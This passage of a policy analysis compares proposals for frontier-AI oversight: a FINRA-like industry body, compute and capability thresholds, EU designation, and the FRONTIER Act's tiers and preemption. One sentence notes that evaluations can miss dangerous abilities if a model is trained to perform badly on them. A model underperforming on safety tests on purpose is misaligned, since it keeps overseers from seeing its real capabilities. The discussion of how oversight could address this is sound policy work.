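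Three days later, Bloomberg reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop another plan (*US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models*, in Claims Journal). *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries* (Mueller, 2026) reports that Bessent had taken an interest in AI after banks warned that advanced models could threaten the payment systems they depend on. At the end of July, *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) set out the most detailed of the four designs.

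| | Google | Hassabis | Bessent's reported plan | Thomas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of a frontier model, at first anyone above 10^26 FLOP | Developers whose models reach set scores on benchmarks | Not public | Anyone maintaining a model of 10^26 FLOP or more, plus designated evaders |
| Who sets the line | The standards agency NIST, or the FARO | The industry body | Not public | The government supervisor |
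| Is it compulsory? | Yes, for developers of frontier models | Not at first | Not public | Yes, by statute |
| Supervisor | Commerce, Treasury or Energy, for example | A federal agency, not named | SEC | An agency in the Commerce Department, built from CAISI |
| Who pays | Industry | Mostly industry | Not public | Companies that sell computing power |

*A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, by Hassabis, proposes that developers share their models with the body up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models for dangerous cyber and biological abilities and for signs of deception. Taking part would be voluntary until the tests had been shown to work. After that, a frontier model would have to pass them before anyone could deploy it in the United States. The body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading laboratories.

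Google proposes starting with annual audits, in which outside auditors would check whether a developer had followed its own safety framework and report confidentially to the FARO. Audits of whether a model met common safety standards would follow once those standards existed. In its early years, a FARO would therefore add little to what Illinois will require of large developers from 2028, except that it would apply nationwide.

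Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, prefers a government agency like the one that certifies aircraft, with the power from the first day to block a release, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026).

### Where the plans stand in December 2026

No such body exists yet. In July, Hassabis said in an interview for Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) that he wanted one operating before the end of the year. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) lists the heads of Microsoft and Block among his backers. At the time, the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, was reviewing Bessent's plan, but President Trump had not yet seen it.

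By October, the administration favoured a looser approach. Sada El-Balad's *وزير الخزانة الأمريكي : التحذيرات من مخاطر الذكاء الاصطناعي "مبالغ فيها وغير مفيدة* reports that Bessent called on the laboratories to regulate themselves, and that Trump rejected new federal rules in favour of the White House Accord. Trump's June order on reviewing models had already stopped short of licensing, so Congress would almost certainly have to create any compulsory body.

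Democrats won both houses in November, and Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, find it unclear what form the party's AI legislation will take. Some competing proposals don't rely on an SRO. Baker Botts explain that Anthropic's draft bill would use outside evaluators registered with the Commerce Department. Bills from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*.

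Thomas suggests that the president could begin without Congress by using the Defense Production Act to sponsor a voluntary agreement between developers. The agreement would protect them from antitrust claims when they coordinated on safety. The government could then buy AI only from companies that followed the resulting standards, though this would again do little to attract developers that don't want public contracts.

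### Thomas's membership rule

Thomas would require any organisation that maintains a model trained with 10^26 operations or more to join the industry body. His rule has no revenue test, so it would cover a well-funded laboratory with no sales, which would have only lower-tier duties in California. Models used only internally would also have to pass the body's safety evaluations. The rule would close two of the largest gaps in the state laws, at least for models above the compute threshold.

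The word "maintaining" could be read too broadly. A cloud company that stores a copy of someone else's very large open-weight model arguably maintains it. Thomas sets separate rules for such companies, so he probably means developers, but a statute would have to make that clear.

Below 10^26, the supervisor could designate entrants that were "plainly structured to evade the rules". A laboratory that split one training programme between two shell companies would be an obvious case. A small company that distilled a capable model because it couldn't afford a large one would not be evading the rules, so Thomas's rule would not cover it even if its model were dangerous. The European Commission's power to designate is broader because it doesn't depend on the developer's motives.

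Foreign developers would have to follow the body's rules without a vote or a board seat. Testing for cyber and biological dangers requires security clearances that foreign nationals can't get, and Thomas thinks Congress would never let a Chinese company help write rules for the American market or test the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. He compares foreign developers to foreign companies that list shares in New York under rules they had no part in writing.

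Thomas would enforce much of this through American businesses. If a foreign developer keeps its weights private and sells access, cloud hosts and resellers could not offer the model until the SRO had certified the version for the American market. Hadfield's proposal also works through customers, but it depends on the foreign developer registering. For open-weight models, Thomas's plan requires nothing from the developer. The supervisor would test them at public expense and register those that passed, and American businesses could deploy only registered models. A business would also have to attest, under penalty, that it had not fine-tuned the model to weaken its safeguards or make it more dangerous.

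Thomas does not say how capable an open model must be before it has to be registered. If the register covered only models above 10^26 operations, businesses could use Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 freely, since it is probably well below that line. A hospital would need government clearance even for a tiny model that sorts its post if the register covered every open model. A capability test would be more sensible than either option. Thomas wants one to replace the compute threshold eventually, but the register would need one for open models from the start.

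### Who should set the threshold

Members would be tempted to choose a threshold that suited them, and they could give a respectable technical reason for it. Suppose four members have each trained a model with more than 3 × 10^26 operations, and a newcomer is about to launch a cheaper rival trained with 8 × 10^25. The members could lower the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25, which would make the newcomer wait 30 days for testing while their own models stayed on sale. If they instead planned to sell many models of the newcomer's size themselves, they would gain by keeping the threshold at 10^26, however dangerous the smaller models became.

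Thomas therefore gives the supervisor control of the threshold and lets the SRO only advise on it. Hoefer also argues that members shouldn't control the perimeter. The Cato Institute article opposes a single industry body and would leave capability thresholds to CAISI. Hassabis would let the industry body choose the benchmarks, which seems a mistake even with the independent majority he wants on its board.

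Government control also has a drawback. Thomas points out that the president can now remove the leaders of independent agencies at will, so a new administration could, for political reasons, change which developers the rules cover, much as administrations have rewritten the Financial Stability Oversight Council's guidance.

### Three developers under the design

Consider a large American laboratory, a start-up with one very large model, and a Chinese developer of open-weight models.

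| | Large laboratory | Start-up | Chinese developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 4 × 10^26 | 1.2 × 10^26 | 6 × 10^24 |
| Yearly revenue | $3 billion | None | $100 million |
| Position in California now | Upper tier | Lower tier, no civil penalty | Not covered |
| SRO member under Thomas's design | Yes | Yes | No |
| Vote on the rules | Yes | Yes | No |
| Condition for use in the US | The model passes the SRO's tests | The model passes the SRO's tests | The supervisor puts the model on its register |
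| Who pays for a breach | The laboratory | The start-up | The American business that runs the model |

The main change for the large laboratory is that others could stop a release. It would also lose less by being careful, because no American rival could take its customers by staying outside the scheme. This is Thomas's main argument for compulsion, and it is convincing for competition between American laboratories. Customers could still move to the Chinese developer if its model got onto the register quickly or if nobody enforced the rules for hosts.

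The start-up would go from having almost no enforceable duties to having the same ones as the laboratory, and it would get a vote. Thomas would fund the SRO through a levy on companies that sell computing power, which they would pass on to customers. He gives no rate, but at 1 per cent the start-up would pay about $840,000, because the chips for its training run cost about $84 million on Heim and Koessler's estimates. A laboratory that spent $5 billion on computing would pay $50 million. The levy is fair to small companies in that it scales with spending, but a month's delay could hurt the start-up more than the laboratory because the start-up has nothing else to sell.

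Under Hassabis's benchmark rule, the start-up would be exempt if its model were huge but good only at translation. The Chinese developer's model would count as a frontier model if it scored high enough. Hassabis says the framework could apply to open models from any country, but he doesn't explain who would submit one for testing if its developer refused.

### Would the industry control its regulator?

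Many groups distrust the idea. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others urged the Senate in September to let the government, "not AI companies", set binding standards. Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* makes a related complaint, that Google is helping to decide which dangers count as AI problems.

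Thomas replies that technology companies already influence AI policy through private lobbying, and that an SRO would at least move some of this into a public process. He also thinks that roughly a dozen members would be easier to watch than FINRA's thousands. Under his design, the supervisor could require the SRO to write a rule on a given subject by a deadline, and could write its own if the SRO's response was inadequate.

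These protections are sensible, but companies would still write most of the first drafts of the rules. Thomas himself notes that the SEC rarely uses its power to edit an SRO's rules, so the groups have reason to doubt that a supervisor's approval would make company-drafted rules equivalent to government standards.

Thomas relies heavily on the board. FINRA's has 12 public governors and 10 from the industry, and he wants independent governors to outnumber industry ones by two or three. On a board of seven independents and five industry governors, the companies would need two independent votes for a majority. But Thomas would also require every new independent governor to win a majority of both groups, so three of the five industry governors could block any candidate. He wants independents whom the industry respects, but over several years the veto could fill the board with people who rarely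 oppose the industry.

Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, similarly worry that FINRA's public governors may drift from public priorities. They compare industry funding to that of the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the companies whose debt they rated. They propose paying for the writing of safety standards with money from outside the industry, and spending the industry's money on shared testing tools. Any funding agreement would also require developers to guarantee access to their models, including internal ones. Guaranteed access seems a stronger protection than a slim majority on the board, since a regulator can do little if it sees only what a company chooses to show it, whoever its governors are.

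### Could members shut out rivals?

Thomas considers this less of a danger than in broking, where many firms are small. He argues that frontier models already cost billions of dollars in computing power, so compliance costs can't keep many rivals out. That is true of the leaders but not of every company near the regulatory perimeter. The start-up spent about $84 million on chips for its training run, and a few million dollars of testing might affect whether its investors stay.

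The more serious danger is that members could use the rules or the tests to delay a rival. In finance, belonging to an SRO did not stop dealers on the Nasdaq market from avoiding prices that ended in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between their buying and selling prices wide. After this "odd eighths" scandal emerged in 1994, the SEC required more diverse boards, including seats for the public.

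Giving the supervisor control of the threshold would help, as would Thomas's requirement that the supervisor approve new rules. Hoefer usefully proposes that any compulsory scheme end after five years unless Congress votes to renew it. The body would then have to show that it improved security without becoming a cartel for the largest laboratories.

### Is it constitutional?

American courts let private bodies help regulate only if public officials keep the final say. The leading recent case concerns Alpine Securities, a brokerage that FINRA tried to expel through a fast-track procedure. In 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington held at a preliminary stage that FINRA probably couldn't expel a member before the SEC had reviewed the merits. Expulsion would have forced Alpine out of the securities business, so a later appeal might have come too late. FINRA then changed its rules, and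 a federal district court rejected Alpine's broader challenge in April 2026, according to Hoefer's article.

Courts have therefore constrained FINRA without abolishing it. An AI body could face the same problem whenever it refused to pass a model. If an appeal took six months, the model might be out of date by the time the developer won, so the refusal would be final in practice. The Cato Institute article recommends fixed deadlines for the agency's review and, in some cases, letting the developer release the model with temporary safeguards during the appeal.

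*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) raises a broader objection based on the Constitution's Appointments Clause. The clause requires officials with real executive power to take office through a process that involves Congress, such as Senate confirmation, but FINRA's staff enforce federal law without any such appointment. Morgan's organisation, the Washington Legal Foundation, made this argument in a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC*. If the courts accepted the argument, it would threaten both FINRA and any AI regulator modelled on it.

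Thomas's priority is a private board whose members the president can't remove, because the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies. Morgan objects that such a board would give federal power to people who were never properly appointed. Thomas tries to reduce the legal risk by reserving large fines and the suspension of released models mainly for the supervisor, with appeals to the courts.

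This protection makes the body slower. In April, Thomas expected minor rule changes to take effect immediately, as at FINRA, but by July he said the supervisor must approve every new rule. According to the Cato Institute article, the central difficulty is that a private regulator loses more of the speed it was created for as the government supervises it more closely. The article proposes several specialist bodies, with one for cyber risks under the government's cybersecurity agency and another for biology under the health department. The agencies would keep the power to block a model. This might satisfy the courts more easily, but a laboratory would have to deal with several regulators for one model and could try to steer the model towards the most lenient.

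### Models that anyone can download

Moonshot released Kimi K3, which Claims Journal describes as a rival to more expensive American systems, the same week that Bloomberg reported Bessent's plan. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, accused America of "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of models. His complaint would be a strong objection to a body that governed only American developers. Thomas's rules for hosts would partly address it, because they would prevent a business in Ohio from using any untested model, whether Chinese or American.

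Thomas admits that nobody can stop a determined person from getting a foreign model. He expects his rules to work mainly for businesses, which he says account for most use and much of the risk. But a company that fears a fine is not very likely to help build a biological weapon, and the people most likely to misuse a model are the least likely to check whether it is on a register.

The rules could still make misuse harder. The largest open models need expensive machines, so many attackers would have to rent them, and an American cloud company allowed to run only registered models might turn them away. But an attacker could rent from a company abroad or run a smaller model on their own computer. The register would also hinder defenders. If clearance had taken two months, Hugging Face could not lawfully have used GLM-5.2 to defend itself in July 2026.

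As a long-term solution, Thomas and Google both favour agreements under which each country tests its own developers' models and accepts the others' approvals. Open-weight models would then be tested before publication, the only point at which testing can prevent their spread. Such agreements would also require the Chinese government to make Moonshot and Z.ai submit to tests that American officials trusted.

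## How can the line be moved as AI changes?

Thomas would let a government supervisor move the threshold for the industry body he proposes. The officials who enforce the American state laws cannot change the 10^26 figure, while the European Commission can change its own threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

There are five main ways to change whom a law covers. The delays below are rough estimates based on the legal steps.

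| Method | Example | Steps | Likely delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Changing California's 10^26 figure | A bill, votes in both houses, the governor's signature | About a year in California, often several years in Congress |
| Delegated rule | The Commission's power over the 10^25 figure | Drafting and consultation, then three to six months for objections | Six months to a year |
| Yearly review | California's Department of Technology | A recommendation, then a new statute | A year or more |
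| Designation | The Commission names a model | Gathering evidence, then a decision | Months |
| Expiry date | A federal draft of June 2026 | The rules lapse unless Congress renews them | Three years, fixed in advance |

### New statutes and yearly reviews

California's Department of Technology must send the legislature its first recommendations on SB 53's definitions by 1 January 2027. If legislators passed a bill in response that year, the new definitions would normally take effect in January 2028.

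A bill can also fail for reasons unrelated to where it draws the line. Utah's HB 286 had almost the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that minors might use would also have needed a child protection plan. The bill passed a House committee without dissent. *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate's majority leader it was "categorically opposed" to the bill. The bill got no further, but its Republican sponsor, Doug Fiefia, plans to bring it back in the next session, according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

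Legislators can avoid repeated votes by letting an agency set the threshold. Under the final text of SB 1047, a state agency could, starting in 2027, have replaced the threshold of 10^26 operations, though only the legislature could have changed the $100 million cost test. President Biden's 2023 order on AI set thresholds of 10^26 operations for most models and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, to apply until the Commerce Department wrote its own. The lower threshold would not have applied to Developer I's models if they were trained mostly on ordinary text.

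Agencies can act faster than legislatures and often know more about a technical field. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that courts can strike down a regulation on grounds that don't apply to statutes. Rules that rest on an executive order are even weaker. President Trump revoked Biden's order, including its thresholds, in January 2025.

### The Commission's power over 10^25

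Article 51 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5*, requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does this through a delegated act, a rule it makes under a power the Act gives it. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this period to six months.

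The threshold is still 10^25. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that experts and EU governments had urged an update because the figure dated from 2023 and tens of models would soon exceed it. The Commission had not committed to an update, but an internal note listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

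The same note gave low priority to work on the criteria for systemic risk, presumably those for designation. If the Commission raised the threshold before doing this work, it could reduce coverage where it matters. Raising it to 10^26 would release D, E, F and G from the upper tier. E and G are harmless, but D and F are not, and the Commission could then bring those two back only by designating them.

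### Designation and the right to contest it

To designate a model below the threshold, the Commission must find that its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII of the AI Act lists seven criteria:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute
- the kinds of input and output the model handles
- results on benchmarks and other tests of ability
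- reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users
- the number of registered end users

The scientific panel that can alert the Commission to a model below the threshold has 60 independent experts and had held its first meeting by the end of July 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

After six months, a designated developer can ask the Commission to reassess the model, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. It can also challenge the decision in the EU's courts, but its duties normally continue in the meantime.

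Developer I's model would be hard to fit into this list. It is small, used little compute, and has no registered users to count because people download it. The Commission would have to rely mainly on test results and might have to run the tests itself. It needs fewer votes than America's FSOC did but could be just as reluctant to use its power.

### Rules that expire

An expiry date forces legislators to look at the line again. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released on 4 June 2026, would have required frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue to have safety frameworks and outside audits. It would also have stopped states from regulating how companies build AI models. The transparency and audit duties and the freeze on state laws would all have ended after three years unless Congress renewed them, according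 to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

Three years is too long to leave the line fixed, and nobody could have adjusted it during that time without a new statute. Fiefia, who opposed the freeze, called that period "a lifetime in AI". Three years is also too short, because if Congress were deadlocked when the period ended, the federal duties would disappear even if they were working well. The states could then regulate again, but they would need time to pass or revive their laws.

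### A threshold that follows the largest model

A relative threshold covers every model whose training run is at least a set fraction of the largest so far. Suppose that fraction is one-tenth. Among the ten invented developers, A has the largest run, at 4 × 10^26 operations. The next year, A trains a model using five times as many operations, and the other nine keep their current models.

| | This year | Next year |
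|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | 4 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^27 |
| Line at one-tenth | 4 × 10^25 | 2 × 10^26 |
| Developers covered | A, B, C, D, E | A, B |

A threshold set as a fraction of the largest training run rises as spending grows, without new legislation. This suits lawmakers who want to cover only the most advanced models. Kumar and Manning expect a threshold at one-tenth of the largest run to cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

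But in the second year the rule no longer covers D, although its model is as dangerous as before. A relative threshold therefore worsens the problem of capable models that need little compute, because the threshold rises while the compute needed for a given ability falls. By Epoch AI's estimates, covering Kimi K2.5 would require a threshold no higher than about one-eightieth of Grok 4's training compute.

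The rule is also harder to apply. Developers often keep their training compute secret, and a company planning a training run can't know whether a rival's run will move the line before its own finishes. A regulator could solve the second problem by publishing one threshold each January, based on the largest run reported the year before. It would still need the legal power to make the largest developers report their compute.

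### Covering models that pass a dangerous-ability test

A capability trigger covers a model if tests show that it can, for example, help a novice make a biological weapon or break into well-defended networks. These capabilities are much more closely tied to the danger than compute is, and the trigger would also cover distilled models that have them.

The developer, a government body such as CAISI, or an independent evaluator could run the test, but whoever runs it needs access to the model. The government can download the weights of an open-weight model or buy access to a model on sale. But it can't test a model that a developer uses only internally unless the developer agrees or the law requires the developer to cooperate. A legal duty to cooperate has to apply before anyone knows the test result, so the law needs an initial threshold based on something else, such as compute or spending.

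To avoid testing, an early version of SB 1047 would have covered models that "could reasonably be expected" to match one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. The developer would have had to predict its model's benchmark scores, and a court might have had to decide whether the prediction was reasonable.

A two-stage law would be clearer. Suppose every developer with at least 5 × 10^24 operations must have its model tested, at a cost of $500,000, and only those whose models fail the safety test have further duties. Nine of the ten invented developers would pay for a test, at a total cost of $4.5 million. If the tests were perfect, the law would cover exactly the five developers worth covering, and the net gain would be $172.5 million, compared with $165 million under the simple 10^25 threshold.

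That advantage depends on how good the tests are. If they missed only D, the net gain would fall to $148.5 million, well below that of the simple threshold. Tests can miss dangerous abilities because the testers don't try hard enough to bring them out, or because a developer trains the model to do badly on them. For now, it seems safer to require testing above a low compute threshold, and to apply the main duties above a higher one whatever the test results, than to rely on tests alone.

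### The FRONTIER Act

After criticism of the June draft, Obernolte and Trahan moved its main safety provisions into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925; U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which they introduced on 23 July. The bill keeps the 10^26 trigger but replaces the $500 million revenue test with two tests that combine revenue and spending. Both tests count the previous 36 months and include affiliates.

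| Tier | Financial test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Transparency report for each new model; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $50 million **and** AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Published safety framework, yearly audit, registration, quarterly summaries of risks from internal use |
| Very large frontier developer | Revenue over $5 billion **and** AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside body, with a report at least every six months |

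The yearly audit checks whether a large developer followed its own framework. The licensed body must judge whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are adequate, which is a stronger requirement than any in the state laws.

Coverage depends on a developer's revenue as well as its investment in research and development, so Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, was only partly right when he praised it for tying coverage to that investment (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). The funded laboratory with no sales would stay in the lowest tier for as long as it sold nothing, even though it spends $1.5 billion a year. The conglomerate would also be in that tier if it kept spending $300 million a year on AI, since that comes to only $900 million over three years.

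Even so, the lowest tier would matter more than it does in California. Any frontier developer could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day for each violation. It would also have to report unauthorised access to a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt.

The Commerce secretary could suspend the development, deployment or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it only after a new finding. The order would also cover later models trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly acted with them, so an independent company that had distilled the model could keep developing and deploying its own version.

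No other part of the federal government could restrict a frontier model on the same grounds. This might prevent another suspension like Fable 5's, unless officials gave a different reason.

### What a ceiling and a floor would do

Federal law can preempt, or displace, state law. A federal floor displaces only weaker state laws, while a ceiling also displaces stronger ones. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would set a ceiling for rules on incident reporting, outside audits, and transparency about catastrophic risks. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, and protect minors. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets for preemption.

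Suppose a state requires every developer that has trained a model using more than 10^25 operations, whatever its revenue, to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 15 days. All ten hypothetical developers have customers in the state.

| Developers | State law alone | With a federal ceiling | With a federal floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | State duties | Federal duties only | Federal duties, plus any stricter state duties |
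| D, E, F, G | State duties | **No frontier duties** | State duties |
| H, I, J | None | None | None |

Under the ceiling, Congress would release four developers from the state's rules without covering them itself. On the earlier figures, this would reduce net benefit by $39 million a year, because D and F are dangerous. The floor would keep all four covered and would also extend the protection of A, B and C's federal duties to customers in states with no law.

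The July text leaves some doubt about D to G. Its preemption clause applies to state duties on AI developers of any size, but its parts on transparency and audits refer to "catastrophic risks", which the bill defines as risks from frontier models. The state could therefore argue that the clause does not cover its framework requirement for smaller models. That argument would not apply to its reporting rule, because the clause's part on incidents covers any AI model.

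A floor leaves open who decides whether a state law is "more protective", a question raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The invented state law covers more developers than the federal bill but gives them 15 days to report an incident, while the bill gives 72 hours. If a court compared the laws one duty at a time, D to G would still have to report within 15 days. If it compared them as a whole, it might find the entire state law preempted. Utah's HB 286, which has the same 15-day deadline, could lose its reporting rule even under a floor.

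*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on LessWrong, warns that if a court struck down the federal transparency requirements in the July bill, states might still be unable to impose their own. Nothing in the bill makes the ban on state rules depend on the federal duties.

### The November rewrite and its prospects

On 19 November, after Democrats had won both houses of Congress, Trahan published an outline that would turn the ceiling into a floor. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that the full text was not yet public. The new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors, according to Lau and colleagues' summary of a Politico report. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

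The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so Trahan would have to reintroduce it. A Democratic House could pass her version without Republican votes. In the Senate, Democrats will have 56 seats, four short of the 60 votes normally needed to end debate. Even if the bill passed both chambers, President Trump could veto it. His administration's March 2026 framework called for sweeping preemption of state AI laws and opposed a new federal body to regulate AI broadly (Lennett, 2026, *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation*).

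A floor also removes much of the industry's reason to support a federal law. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one standard for all 50 states and argues that conflicting rules are especially costly for small companies. That concern is fair for AI laws in general, but frontier laws that start at 10^26 operations affect few small companies, and the three state laws are already much alike. His association estimates that preemption would improve the federal budget by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, but the figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

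Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center, suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. This could give companies most of the consistency they want, but only if Congress also matched the widest state coverage. Otherwise, whether developers like D and F are covered would still depend on state law.

A federal floor is unlikely to become law in 2027 without concessions to Republicans. A compromise might preempt state rules only for developers that have federal duties. Companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations would then follow only federal rules, and states could still regulate companies below that threshold.

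### Which way would officials move the line?

A flexible threshold makes it harder for developers to plan. Suppose a developer is halfway through a training run of 8 × 10^25 operations when a regulator lowers the threshold from 10^26 to 5 × 10^25. The developer chose its staff, budget and release date assuming it would have no frontier duties. Advance notice solves most of the problem. Under the FRONTIER Act, a new threshold would take effect at least 180 days after publication and would not apply to earlier obligations.

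A regulator with wide discretion could also lower the line to bring in a company the government disliked, or to expand its own responsibilities. Legislators can reduce this danger by setting upper and lower limits on the line and requiring the regulator to publish its reasons for moving it. Clear limits would also help a regulator defend its decisions in court, because American judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. They also expect Congress to speak clearly when it delegates a decision of great economic importance.

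So far, though, most visible pressure has been to narrow coverage. California's legislators raised the revenue threshold in SB 53 to satisfy opponents, and SB 1047 lost its capability test after complaints that the bill would stifle innovation.

The FRONTIER Act would build the same tendency into the law. A Commerce Department official would review the compute and financial thresholds at least every two years but could only raise them. The official would have to consider improvements in algorithms and cover the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. By the first review, a model trained with about 10^25 operations might match one trained with 10^26 today. Even if the official concluded that such a model was dangerous, they could not lower the compute threshold to cover it.
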